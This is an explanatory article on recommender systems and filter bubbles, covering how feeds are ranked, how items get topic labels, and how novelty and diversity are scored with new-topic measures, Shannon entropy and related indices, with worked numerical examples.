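# Novelty and diversity in recommender systems: new-topic scores, topic entropy and filter bubbles

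## Recommenders, topics and the fear of filter bubbles

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person from a collection too large for anyone to look through. The items can be news articles, songs, videos, posts or products. YouTube and Netflix use recommenders to fill their home pages, and Facebook, TikTok and X use them to order their feeds. Most recommenders pick items by relevance, meaning the system's estimate of how likely a person is to want an item, based on what that person and similar people did before.

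In 2011 the American activist Eli Pariser argued that recommender systems isolate people by showing them more of what they already like and less of everything else. Researchers who share his concern also score recommendations for novelty and diversity, in addition to relevance. A novelty score records whether an item's topic is new to the person, and a diversity score, usually Shannon entropy, measures how evenly a set of items is spread over topics. Both scores require a system that chooses items, a person who responds to them and a topic label on every item.

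### How a recommender fills a feed

The advertising recommender at the Chinese shopping site Taobao has a few hundred milliseconds to choose among billions of items, which is a typical scale for the task (*MUSE*, 2025). No company can run its best model on every item in that time, so engineers split the work into stages. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) lists these as recall, coarse ranking, fine ranking and re-ranking. Recall, also called candidate generation, uses a lightweight method to select about a thousand candidates. The ranking stages run heavier models on those. Re-ranking then adjusts the order for other aims, including diversity, fairness and monetisation (*E2E-GRec*, 2025). Systems therefore tend to address diversity last, when reordering cannot add topics missing from the candidates.

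X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed, so outsiders can follow the steps there. As X (2026) describes them, candidates come partly from accounts the person follows and partly from the rest of the network. For the wider search, one neural network turns the person's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers match best. Filters drop duplicates, old posts and posts the person has already seen. A larger network then reads the person's record of likes, replies and shares and predicts, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen actions, from a like to a report for abuse. The score is a weighted sum:

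score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 5 and a block −20 (these weights are invented). A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block scores 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.13. A more provocative post, with chances of 6%, 3% and 0.2%, scores 0.06 + 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.17 and ranks higher. So "relevance" on a real platform reflects the company's choice of weights as well as the person's tastes.

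X's network also scores each candidate independently of the others, so a tenth football post gets the same prediction whether or not nine others appear above it. X lowers the scores of repeated authors to add variety, but ten different authors may all be posting about the same match. The published code is also limited as evidence. Wiedemann cautions in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that it is less transparent than it looks, because earlier versions openly showed preferences for particular accounts, whereas a trained model now controls the selection.

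When a person responds to a feed, the system logs the response and the company uses the log to update its predictions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* defines engagement as any score built only from a user's moment-to-moment actions. It explains that platforms rely on engagement because, although they care about revenue and long-term retention, they can't trace either to the placement of a single post, whereas they can record clicks immediately for every post. The choice of signal still matters. YouTube optimised for clicks until 2012, and misleading thumbnails became common; it then switched to expected watch time.

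### Exposure and engagement

Exposure is what the system puts on a person's screen, and engagement is what the person clicks, plays or reads from it. If a news app shows a reader ten headlines each morning, for example, all ten count as exposure, but only the ones the reader opens count as engagement.

| Topic | On screen Monday | Opened Monday | On screen Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 4 | 3 | 6 |
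| Politics | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Health | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Astronomy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On Monday her exposure covers four topics and is 40% football, while her engagement covers two topics and is 75% football. The gap comes from her own choices, since the app showed her more topics than she opened. On Tuesday, after the app has updated on her clicks, her exposure narrows to three topics and is 60% football. If the app had shown Monday's mix again and she had again opened mostly football, a study of her clicks would have found a narrow range of topics, while a study of what the app showed her would have found no change.

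The log is also incomplete. She didn't open the one astronomy headline, perhaps because the subject bores her or because the headline was dull and at the bottom of the list. If the app shows her no astronomy on Tuesday, she has no chance to correct its estimate. The app has no direct evidence from her about cookery, which never appeared.

Exposure needs to be measured carefully because people don't scroll to the end of their feeds. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Instagram reported that its users in 2016 saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. Counting everything the system recommended therefore overstates what people saw. Ranking also affects which posts people see before they stop scrolling, even on a platform that only reorders posts from accounts they already follow.

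### How an item gets its topic

Someone has to label the headlines by topic before anyone can tell whether the app's reader saw a wide or narrow mix. In newsrooms, editors often assign each article a section or a set of tags. Platforms with too many items to label by hand train a classifier to assign categories from a fixed list. The code that X released in May 2026 includes a component that sorts posts into categories.

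Researchers who lack usable labels often fit a topic model, which infers topics from the text. The classic one is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats each topic as a set of probabilities over words and each document as a blend of topics. For example, "goal", "keeper" and "penalty" might be likely under one topic, and "vote" and "minister" under another. The researcher chooses the number of topics in advance, and the algorithm searches for the word probabilities and blends that best account for the words in the documents. An article might be 70% topic 12 and 30% topic 5. The model doesn't name the topics, so a person has to read the most likely words in topic 12 and decide to call it football.

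BERTopic, a newer tool, uses a language model to convert each document into a list of numbers that captures its meaning. It then compresses these lists, groups documents whose lists are similar, and picks out the words that distinguish each group from the rest. By default, it gives each document a single topic, but leaves documents that aren't close to any group without one.

All these methods require choosing how finely to divide topics, and that choice affects every later measurement. Suppose a reader's history holds twenty articles on football, ten on tennis and ten on cycling. If all forty are labelled "sport", the reader has followed one topic and has no topic diversity. If each sport has its own label, the same articles cover three topics and are fairly well spread. An article on rowing would then count as a new topic only under the second set of labels. Either set is valid, but a diversity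 figure from a study with 15 categories can't be compared with one from a study with 300. Topic labels also leave out stance, so articles arguing for more immigration and for less can both be labelled "immigration".

### Pariser's claim

Pariser made the case in the book *The Filter Bubble*. In an extract published by Outlook Business as *Cause for Concern*, he describes the filters behind search engines and feeds as "prediction engines". They extrapolate from what a person has done and what similar people like. Together they create a separate universe of information for each person, which he calls the filter bubble.

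He grants that people have always favoured media that suited them, but he thinks it is new that each person is alone in the bubble, cannot see it and did not choose to enter it. Someone who turns on Fox News knows roughly what slant to expect, while someone who searches Google doesn't know what the company has guessed about them. His thesis is therefore causal: personalisation makes people's information narrower than it would otherwise have been, given the same tastes. Narrow information alone isn't evidence of this, since anyone with a favourite newspaper could have it too.

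Pariser was less precise about what gets narrower. In an interview, The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he worries that people will miss subjects such as Afghanistan, which they seldom click on but need to hear about because there is a war there. In a newspaper article from the same month, which survives in abridged form as Who Built America?'s *The Filter Bubble*, he worries that the web will return only opinions that fit a person's established point of view. He also notes there that two people who search Google for "Egypt" may get quite different results, which is a third concern, since two people can see different things while each still sees a wide range.

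In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) trace the same spread through the book, from lost chance encounters to "invisible autopropaganda". They then coded 40 empirical studies and found researchers looking for the bubble in three places: what the system recommends, what users do with it, and what users come to prefer. In the app above, these are what appears on the screen on Tuesday, what the reader clicked on Monday, and whether the reader still cares about astronomy a year later.

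The most testable definition comes from *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?* (Michiels, Leysen and colleagues, 2022). It defines a technological filter bubble as a decrease over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations, along any dimension of diversity, caused by choices made by the parties to the recommendation. The definition therefore concerns what users are shown, and it requires a cause. Because it covers both topics and viewpoints, anyone who uses it has to say which of them became less diverse. Usage is far from settled, and *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) lists this definition with four others, including one in which people isolate themselves by choosing whom to talk to. In the sense closest to Pariser's argument, a filter bubble is a narrowing of exposure caused by personalisation.

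### Echo chambers and polarisation

Many writers use "echo chamber" for the same thing. Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, argues that this confuses two things that can cut a person off from outside views. In an epistemic bubble, other voices are missing. Nguyen's example is a group of reliable aesthetics professors who keep one another up to date on opera and ballet but never hear about developments in rap or their country's slide into fascism. A filter bubble is an epistemic bubble that technology produces.

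Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community that creates a large gap in trust between members and non-members. It discredits outsiders as dishonest, malicious or unreliable, and inflates the standing of insiders. Members must share a core set of beliefs, including the reasons for distrusting outsiders. Nguyen draws on a study by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who gave followers rebuttals of opposing views and reasons to dismiss anyone who held them.

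The distinction matters in practice. According to Nguyen, showing people what they have missed can burst a bubble, but the same material may strengthen an echo chamber, because its members have learned in advance to discount it. A measure of exposure would not reliably detect an echo chamber either, since a member may see the other side's articles every day and believe none of them.

Polarisation concerns people's opinions and feelings, not what they see on the screen. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the separation of a public into opposing camps with little middle ground, and treats it as a property of a population. Political scientists distinguish two forms. Issue polarisation means that opinions move apart. For example, one party's average support for a fuel tax might fall from 4 to 2 on a ten-point scale while the other's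 rises from 6 to 8. Affective polarisation means that each side comes to dislike the other more, which can happen even if views on the fuel tax don't change.

### The chain behind the worry

The popular fear of filter bubbles is a sequence of three claims: personalisation narrows the range of topics a person sees, a narrow range of topics means a narrow range of viewpoints, and a narrow range of viewpoints polarises people. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

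Testing whether personalisation narrows the range of topics a person is shown requires a comparison with the feed the same person would have had without it, such as one ordered by date or popularity. A fall in diversity over time is not enough, because news coverage itself narrows in the week of an election and people's interests change for reasons unrelated to the app.

"Diversity" can refer to topics or viewpoints, so it is easy to infer one from the other without noticing. Someone who reads only about immigration may meet every position on it, while someone who reads about politics, health, business and sport in one partisan outlet gets a single outlook. Testing whether more diverse topics bring more diverse viewpoints requires a second set of labels on the same items, for stance or political leaning.

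Researchers can't tell from clicks whether seeing a narrow range of viewpoints polarises people, because people also open things they disagree with. They have to measure opinions or feelings separately, usually with a survey. They also have to change what people see, or find a case where something outside the person changed it. Committed partisans seek out partisan material, so their opinions may be shaping their feeds.

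Stray and colleagues set a similar standard for their own version of the worry, a loop in which what people engage with affects what they see, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with next. They want evidence for each effect, using the same measures throughout. A study of topic labels in a news app and a study of how partisan television shifts votes could not be combined to establish the loop, even if both were sound. They add that the algorithm controls only the effect of engagement on exposure, while the other two effects depend on human psychology and the society around the user.

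Steady topic scores would not rule out a filter bubble. A recommender could keep every topic in the feed but favour one side's articles within each, which would narrow the range of viewpoints without changing the topic scores.

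## Novelty: scoring exposure to new topics

The simplest way to score novelty is to check whether a person has engaged with an item's topic before. An item's new-topic score is 1 if its topic is absent from the person's history and 0 otherwise. The history contains the topic of every item the person clicked, played or read over some period. The same astronomy article can therefore score 1 for a football fan and 0 for an amateur astronomer.

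Huang, Ji and Lin (2025), in *Algorithms vs. Peers*, used this score, which they called "non-redundancy", in an experiment on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Each article had one primary tag from a list of 60, such as education, religion or society. A user's history was the articles they had clicked in the month before the experiment, 12.5 on average. *FlexRec* (2026) applies the same rule to short videos and, with genres in place of topics, to films.

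The yes-or-no score gives the same 0 to a topic someone read about once and a topic they read about daily. Huang and colleagues therefore checked their results with a graded version, 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of articles on that topic the person engaged with in the previous month. Suppose a reader opened twelve articles last month, eight on football, three on politics and one on health, and her news app now shows her four new ones:

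| Topic of new article | Earlier articles (n) | New-topic score | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 8 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Politics | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Health | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Astronomy | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.47 |

These averages describe her exposure because they cover everything on her screen. If she opens only the football and health articles, her engagement averages are 0 and 0.31.

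Adding scores up over time is riskier than averaging them. If astronomy is new to a reader and her history updates after every article, ten astronomy articles in a row add up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93 graded points, almost as many as three articles on three new topics. Under the yes-or-no score, the ten articles total one point. Huang and colleagues held each history fixed at the month before the experiment, so each of the ten would score 1. *When Relevance Meets Novelty* (2025) counts each new category in a list only once and divides by the number of categories in the system. With 60 categories, the ten astronomy articles would together score 1/60.

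### Novelty as unpopularity

In much of the research on recommenders, a novel item is simply one that few people know. The reasoning is that people will find a famous film without help. Lü, Medo and colleagues (2012), in *Recommender Systems*, give a standard formula, which borrows the idea of self-information from information theory:

novelty = log₂(number of users / number of users who have the item)

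In a system with 1,000 users, an item scores 1 bit if 500 users have it and 6.6 bits if ten do.

This score is the same for every user. A blog post about a third-division football club scores high for the football reader, although she has already read eight football articles this month. An eclipse report that half the app's users opened scores only 1 bit, although she has never read about astronomy. The score can also reflect a lack of data, as the primer *Recommender Systems* (2023) notes, because an article published a minute ago has hardly any readers yet.

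### Distance from past items

Vargas and Castells (2011), in *Rank and Relevance in Novelty and Diversity Metrics for Recommender Systems*, describe a more personal alternative, which scores an item by its distance from the items in the person's profile. This distance can be based on the items' features, such as genre, or on how much the same people like both items. They argue that newness comes in degrees, and give the example of the film "Rocky V", which a person can see for the first time without discovering much.

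The new-topic score is a special case of this. Let the distance between two items be 0 if they share a topic and 1 if they don't. The new-topic score is then the distance from a new item to the nearest item in the history. The average distance to the whole history is the share of the history on other topics. For the reader above, that is 0.33 for football, 0.75 for politics, 0.92 for health and 1 for astronomy. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (2023) similarly shows that if every item has one category, ranking systems by average distance is equivalent to ranking them by how often they recommend categories the user already knows.

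Vargas and Castells also objected that most novelty measures ignored whether anyone would see the novel items or want them. Their measure for a list multiplies three quantities for each item and adds up the results:

novelty of a list = C × Σ (chance of seeing the item × chance it is relevant × novelty of the item)

C is a constant that keeps lists comparable. The chance that a user sees an item falls with its position in the list. One example has 1,000 users and two lists of ten items, each with seven items the person likes followed by three the person doesn't. List A puts popular items before obscure ones, and List B puts obscure items first. In this example, an item's novelty is the share of users who have not rated it.

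| What the measure includes | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty only | 0.694 | 0.595 |
| Novelty and position | 0.534 | 0.683 |
| Novelty and relevance | 0.397 | 0.397 |
| All three | 0.337 | 0.554 |

List A scores higher on novelty alone, but only because its eighth item is obscure, and the person doesn't like that item. List A loses this advantage when relevance is counted, and counting position favours List B because its obscure items are where people look.

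They then tested several recommenders on film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from Last.fm. Random recommendations ranked at or near the top on every measure that left out relevance, but dropped sharply when relevance was included. They would also do well on a new-topic score that isn't weighted by relevance, because a random feed contains many topics that a person has never touched and may never want to.

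The tests also showed that less popular recommendations are not always further from a user's profile. On the film data, a recommender that matched genres suggested less popular films than recommenders based on similar users' ratings, but its suggestions were closer to what people had already watched. When Vargas and Castells reordered one system's film recommendations to favour unpopular items, the unpopularity score rose from 0.912 to 0.985, while distance from the profile rose only from 0.763 to 0.773. A platform could therefore report a large gain in "novelty" and still show people much the same subjects as before.

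### Surprise and serendipity

Serendipity usually means a surprise that turns out well. The simplest measure counts novelty only among items that are relevant to the person. Hasan and Bunescu (2023), in *Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise and Serendipity for Recommender Systems*, instead defined surprise as the change in a model's estimate of a reader's tastes. For each topic, the model holds an estimate of how much the reader likes it and a variance that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. Both change after the reader rates a book. Surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new estimate and the old one, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a single topic, with mean m₀ and variance v₀ before the book and m₁ and v₁ after it,

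surprise = ½ [v₁/v₀ + (m₁ − m₀)²/v₀ − 1 − ln(v₁/v₀)]

Serendipity is the rating multiplied by the surprise, with ratings running from −2 for one star to 2 for five stars.

Take a reader who has rated nine crime novels, six with five stars and three with four, and has never read about astronomy. Assume that each book has one topic, that every estimate starts at 0 with a variance of 1, and that ratings also have a random error with a variance of 1. The estimate for crime is now 1.5 with a variance of 0.1. Her next book could then have these results:

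| Next book | Estimate before and after | Surprise | Serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, five stars | 1.50 → 1.55 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Crime, one star | 1.50 → 1.18 | 0.51 | −1.02 |
| Astronomy, five stars | 0 → 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.19 |

Hasan and Bunescu acknowledge that their measure responds to unexpected ratings as well as to new topics. A crime novel that a reader hates is almost as surprising as her first astronomy book, even though she has read about crime before. The measure also requires the reader's rating of the book, so to make recommendations they look for someone with similar tastes whose next book was both surprising and well liked.

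They tested the measure on reading histories from the book site Goodreads, using a topic model with 100 topics. For four readers, they checked 449 books by hand and marked 54 as surprising because their topics had appeared only in passing, or not at all, in earlier books. These labels are close to a human-judged new-topic score. The best Bayesian model identified the surprising books with an average F1 of 56.5%, where F1 combines the share of flagged books that were surprising with the share of surprising books that the model flagged. A simpler method based on distance from past topics reached 42.7%, and random guessing reached at most 19.5%. Four readers, chosen because their histories looked diverse, are too few to settle which method is better in general.

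### Novelty in email networks

The WeChat measures draw on research into how people get new information from one another. According to an influential theory in sociology, acquaintances bring more news than close friends, because close friends tend to know one another and repeat the same things. Aral and Van Alstyne (2011), in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off*, pointed out that people hear from acquaintances less often. They called the volume of messages from a contact "bandwidth" and argued that more varied networks usually have less of it.

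In their example, Alex has one acquaintance who knows items 1 to 4 and another who knows items 5 to 8. Each tells him two items, so he learns four. Beth has two close friends who both know items 1 to 4, and each tells her three. Everything from the first friend is new. Each item from the second has a one-in-four chance of being the one Beth hasn't heard, so she expects to learn 3 + 3 × 1/4 = 3.75 items, slightly fewer than Alex. If everyone knows twelve items instead of four, Beth's friends repeat each other less and she expects to learn 3 + 3 × 9/12 = 5.25, while Alex still learns four. Beth also learns more if her friends' information changes quickly.

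Aral and Van Alstyne tested the idea on more than 125,000 emails from a ten-month period at an executive recruiting firm. An increase of one standard deviation in the diversity of a recruiter's network was associated with a 21% decrease in bandwidth. Greater network diversity and greater bandwidth were each associated with more non-redundant information, calculated as the number of incoming emails multiplied by the diversity of those emails' topics.

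The number of articles a feed shows also matters, but an average new-topic score doesn't account for it. A feed that shows someone 200 articles with an average score of 0.1 has shown them 20 articles on new topics, while friends who share ten articles with an average score of 0.4 have shown them only four.

In *Unpacking Novelty*, Aral and Dhillon separated three kinds of novelty and measured them in two million emails sent and received by 232 employees of a digital media company during 2010. They used a 50-topic model to represent each email as a set of topic shares.

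- Diversity is the spread of topics within a set of messages. A colleague who writes about accounts, projects, IT and parties supplies diverse information.
- Non-redundancy is the amount of information a contact adds to what the person's other contacts already supply. The authors calculate it with a form of Shannon entropy, the measure that the next section explains.
- Uniqueness is how far a contact's topics are from everyone else's. It is the average of (1 − similarity) between that contact's topic mix and the mix from each other contact. If one colleague writes only about sport and nobody else mentions it, that colleague's uniqueness is 1, the maximum, although the messages have no diversity.

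Contacts who wrote more often (those with higher bandwidth) supplied information that was more diverse and less redundant, but also less unique. An increase of one standard deviation in bandwidth was associated with increases of 0.35 standard deviations in diversity and 0.19 in non-redundancy, and a decrease of 0.09 in uniqueness. These are correlations within one company. The published version, *What (Exactly) Is Novelty in Networks?* (2023), reports the same pattern and concludes that whether close or distant contacts bring more novelty depends on the kind of novelty.

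Huang and colleagues cite this work for their definition of novelty, but they measure non-redundancy differently. The email study compares one contact with a person's other contacts in the same month, while the WeChat study compares an article with the person's own past clicks. The WeChat study has no measure of uniqueness, so an article can score 1 even if the person regularly hears about its topic elsewhere.

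### Hard cases for the new-topic score

A new-topic score doesn't detect new information on a topic the person has already read about. If a newspaper reveals that a football club bribed referees, the football reader learns something she didn't know, but the article scores 0, or 0.11 on the graded version, the same as another match report. An article that gives her the other side of a political argument for the first time also scores 0, because she has read about politics before. *When Relevance Meets Novelty* measures new items separately, as the share of items shown today that the system had not shown the person in the past seven days. That measure would count the bribery story as new, but also every new match report.

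If the app shows the reader fifty astronomy headlines and she ignores them all, the fifty-first still scores 1, because her history includes only topics she has clicked. A system can therefore keep its exposure score high by repeatedly showing people topics they ignore. If the history included every topic shown, the score would fall to 0 after the first headline, even if she had scrolled past without noticing it. Researchers sometimes mix these two definitions of history. *When Relevance Meets Novelty* describes new categories as those the user has never been exposed to, but its formula uses the categories the user has clicked. Reporting an engagement score alongside the exposure score helps, since topics she always ignores add nothing to the engagement score.

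Suppose a user read eight articles about cycling three years ago and none since. A new cycling article scores 1 if the history covers only the past month and 0 if it covers everything the user has read. A compromise is to give old articles less weight in the graded score. If their weight halves every six months, the eight articles now count as 8 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.125, and the new one scores 1/1.125 = 0.89. There is no generally agreed rule for choosing the rate. Lü and colleagues list the decay of old opinions as an open problem, and Hasan and Bunescu found that a plain average worked better than giving older books less weight in their simple distance method.

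The length of the history also affects trends. Aral and Dhillon calculated how much new information employees received each month. The amount fell steadily over the year when they compared each month with all earlier months, but showed no such trend when they compared it with the previous month alone. A new-topic score that compares each month with a person's whole past will likewise tend to fall as that past grows, even if the feed hasn't narrowed. To use a falling score as evidence of a filter bubble, researchers need a window of constant length or a comparison group whose histories grow at the same rate.

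Splitting a coarse tag into finer ones can raise an article's score, as with the rowing article in the previous section, but never lower it. Someone who has never read about sport has never read about rowing either, so an article that scored 1 before the split still scores 1. The graded score changes even for sports the person has read about. If their history has forty sport articles, ten of them on tennis, the split raises the score of another tennis article from 1/41 to 1/11. A single tag for everything gives 0 to every item after the first, while a separate tag for every item gives 1 to everything the person hasn't read.

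Topic models often give a document a small share of many topics, so researchers must decide how small a share counts as absent. Hasan and Bunescu found that these small shares dominated an ordinary distance measure. They got better results by looking for the one topic whose share most exceeded its previous peak in the reader's history. Items with no tag also need a rule, and *FlexRec* treats them as not new.

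For someone who has never clicked anything, every article scores 1. A short history also raises scores. Someone with twelve clicks has touched at most twelve of WeChat's 60 tags, so at least 48 still count as new, whereas a heavy user may have touched nearly all of them. Comparing their scores would mostly show who reads more. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing large, randomly formed groups with similar numbers of past clicks, so short histories raised the scores in every group about equally. Hasan and Bunescu used each reader's first 15 books only to estimate the reader's tastes and did not score them. Under the same rule, a WeChat user with the average 12.5 clicks would have no score.

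## Diversity: scoring the breadth of a topic mix with Shannon entropy

A new-topic score rates one item against a person's past. A diversity score rates a whole set of items, such as a feed or a month of clicks, by how many topics it contains and how evenly they share the space. The usual score is Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is a topic's share of the items, and the sum runs over all topics. Suppose a reader clicks ten articles in a week, six on politics, three on sport and one on food.

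| Topic | Share (p) | Surprise (−log₂ p) | Share × surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Sport | 0.3 | 1.74 | 0.52 |
| Food | 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.33 |
| Entropy | | | 1.30 bits |

If one of the ten articles is picked at random, a politics article is little surprise, but a food article is more surprising because it is less likely. The third column gives this surprise, calculated with the same logarithm used to score unpopular items in the previous section. Entropy is the average surprise at the topic of a randomly picked article.

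Entropy also sets a lower limit on the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to guess the topic, here 1.30. Asking "Is it politics?" and then, if the answer is no, "Is it sport?" takes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 questions on average. Logarithms to base 2 give entropy in bits, while natural logarithms give it in nats, here 0.90.

### The range of the score

Entropy is 0 when every item has the same topic. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of topics, when all topics have equal shares. For three topics, the maximum is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A topic with no items adds nothing, but software has to skip it because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

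A short list can't always reach the maximum entropy. Ten articles can't divide equally among three topics, so the best split is four, three and three, which gives 1.57 bits. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) derives the exact maximum for a similar problem, in which many items must share a limited number of recommendation slots. The shortfall grows with the number of tags. Ten articles can cover at most ten of WeChat's 60 tags, so their entropy can't exceed log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, while the maximum for 60 tags is log₂ 60 = 5.91 bits.

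Researchers often divide entropy by its maximum to get a normalised score between 0 and 1, but they don't all use the same maximum. The reader clicked on three topics, so dividing by log₂ 3 gives 1.30/1.58 = 0.82. If the app has ten topics, dividing by log₂ 10 gives 0.39. The first score measures how evenly she spread her clicks over those three topics, and the second is lower because its maximum also includes the seven she never opened.

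### The effective number of topics

Bits are hard to interpret because they are logarithms. Eight equally common topics have an entropy of 3 bits and sixteen have 4, so doubling the number of topics raises the score by only a third. Ecologists had the same difficulty with species, and they solved it by undoing the logarithm:

effective number of topics = exp(H), with H in nats

If H is in bits, the equivalent number of equally common topics is 2 to the power H. The reader's history has an entropy of 0.90 nats, which gives exp(0.90) = 2.45, so her clicks are about as diverse as an equal split among two and a half topics.

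Jost and González-Oreja, in *Midiendo la diversidad biológica*, place this number in a family:

D = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The setting q controls how much rare topics matter. At q = 0 the formula counts the topics and gives 3. As q approaches 1 it gives the exponential of entropy, 2.45. At q = 2 it gives 1/(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 2.17, because squaring the shares makes the largest topic dominate. Jost and González-Oreja prefer the entropy version because it weights each species exactly by its share. They also warn against comparing different raw indices, since their units differ, whereas effective numbers are all on one scale.

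### The same clicks under other measures

Research on recommenders commonly uses three alternatives to entropy and topic counts. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 when all shares are equal and rises as they become unequal. The Gini-Simpson index, a separate measure despite the name, is 1 − Σ p², the chance that two items picked at random with replacement have different topics. Intra-list distance is the average distance between all pairs of items in a list. *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (2022) traces it to a similarity score by Ziegler and colleagues. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) counts intra-list distance and the Gini coefficient among the most prominent diversity measures.

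The table below shows these measures for four histories of ten clicks each. For intra-list distance, two articles are 0 apart if they share a topic and 1 apart if they don't.

| Measure | 10 politics | 5 politics, 5 sport | 6 politics, 3 sport, 1 food | 7 politics, 1 each of sport, food and science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of topics | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
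| Effective number of topics | 1 | 2 | 2.45 | 2.56 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Gini-Simpson index | 0 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Intra-list distance | 0 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Counting topics ignores each topic's share of the mix, so one stray click on food raises the count as much as fifty clicks would. The advantage of a count is that it is easy to understand.

The Gini coefficient measures only evenness. A person who reads only politics gets 0, the score for perfect equality, because there is no other topic to compare it with. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) measures individual diversity this way, over the items each user has consumed, so someone who plays one song a hundred times scores the same as someone who plays a hundred songs once. Including unused topics as zeros avoids this problem. On a list of ten topics, the politics-only reader then scores 0.90 and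 the other three histories score about 0.80. Formulas also differ between tools. The one in WarpRec's *Diversity*, a documentation page for evaluation software, uses a different divisor and would give the main example 0.50 instead of 0.33.

Entropy and the Gini-Simpson index rank the last two histories in opposite order. The reader with seven politics clicks has the higher entropy because she also clicked on three other topics. The Gini-Simpson index gives more weight to the dominance of politics, so her score on it is lower than both the main example's and the two-topic reader's. Both rankings are valid, but a platform that wants people to sample many subjects has more reason to use entropy.

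Intra-list distance follows the Gini-Simpson index here because both depend on pairs of articles. The ten articles in the main example form 45 pairs, of which 27 combine articles on different topics, so the intra-list distance is 27/45 = 0.60. The Gini-Simpson index is slightly lower because it allows the same article to be drawn twice.

None of these scores depends on which topics a person reads. If the reader replaced all her political news with celebrity news, her scores would stay the same.

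### Similar and dissimilar topics

When each item has one topic label, entropy doesn't measure how similar the topics are. Five articles on each of two topics give 1 bit, whether the topics are football and tennis or football and physics. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) make the same objection about music in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*. Someone who plays two Beatles songs equally often has the same entropy over songs as someone who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

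Their alternative starts from more than 850 million playlists. A model places each song in a 40-dimensional space so that songs that often share playlists are close together. A listener's score is the average cosine similarity between each song played and the average of all the songs they played. Cosine similarity is 1 when two songs point in the same direction from the origin and 0 when they are at right angles, so a lower score means broader listening. If the Beatles songs were 20 degrees apart, each would be 10 degrees from their average and the listener would score cos 10° = 0.98. If the funk song and the chant were 90 degrees apart, the score would be cos 45° = 0.71.

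Across Spotify users, this score had a correlation of −0.77 with entropy over genres. The two measures usually agree about who listens broadly, and Anderson and colleagues expected that entropy would have led them to similar conclusions. The choice of measure matters most for people whose genres are similar to each other.

A platform that already has topic labels can make a smaller change by using Rao's quadratic entropy, which multiplies the shares of each ordered pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results. *Bayesian-Guided Diversity in Sequential Sampling for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the measure as combining abundance with pairwise dissimilarity. If football is 0.2 from tennis and 1 from physics, an equal split between football and tennis scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and an equal split between football and physics scores 0.50. The result depends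 on the distances, which someone has to choose.

Intra-list distance can also use graded distances, but averaging them can favour near-duplicates at two extremes over an even spread. On a scale from 0 for light reading to 1 for highly technical, four articles at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 have an average distance of 0.56. Two at 0 and two at 1 average 0.67, although the two articles at each end may be nearly identical. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, proved that maximising the average can select duplicates in this way and found that it did so on MovieLens and Amazon data.

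Ohsaka and Togashi compared intra-list distance with dispersion, the smallest distance between any two items in the list. Dispersion is higher for the evenly spaced articles, at 0.33 versus 0. But a single duplicate pair reduces it to 0, however varied the rest of the list, so all four histories in the table above would score 0. Ohsaka and Togashi conclude that intra-list distance is unsuitable for measuring or increasing this kind of diversity, while dispersion is often good for choosing varied items but less reliable as a measure.

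### How the number of tags changes the result

Splitting a topic into finer ones can raise entropy but never lower it. The exact rule is:

entropy with fine topics = entropy with broad topics + average entropy within each broad topic

The average weights each broad topic by its share. Suppose three of the reader's six politics articles were about elections, two about foreign affairs and one about tax, and all her sport articles were about football. The entropy is 1.46 bits within politics and 0 within sport and food. Her total entropy rises from 1.30 to 1.30 + 0.6 × 1.46 = 2.17 bits, and her effective number of topics rises from 2.5 to 4.5, although she read the same ten articles.

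Normalising doesn't remove the effect and can reverse it. If the site has ten broad topics and 60 fine ones, her normalised entropy falls from 1.30/3.32 = 0.39 with the broad topics to 2.17/5.91 = 0.37 with the fine ones.

At the extreme, every item counts as its own topic. WarpRec computes entropy and the Gini coefficient over items, so a list of ten different articles has an entropy of 3.32 bits even if all ten are about football. The "Shannon entropy" reported in two papers can therefore measure quite different things.

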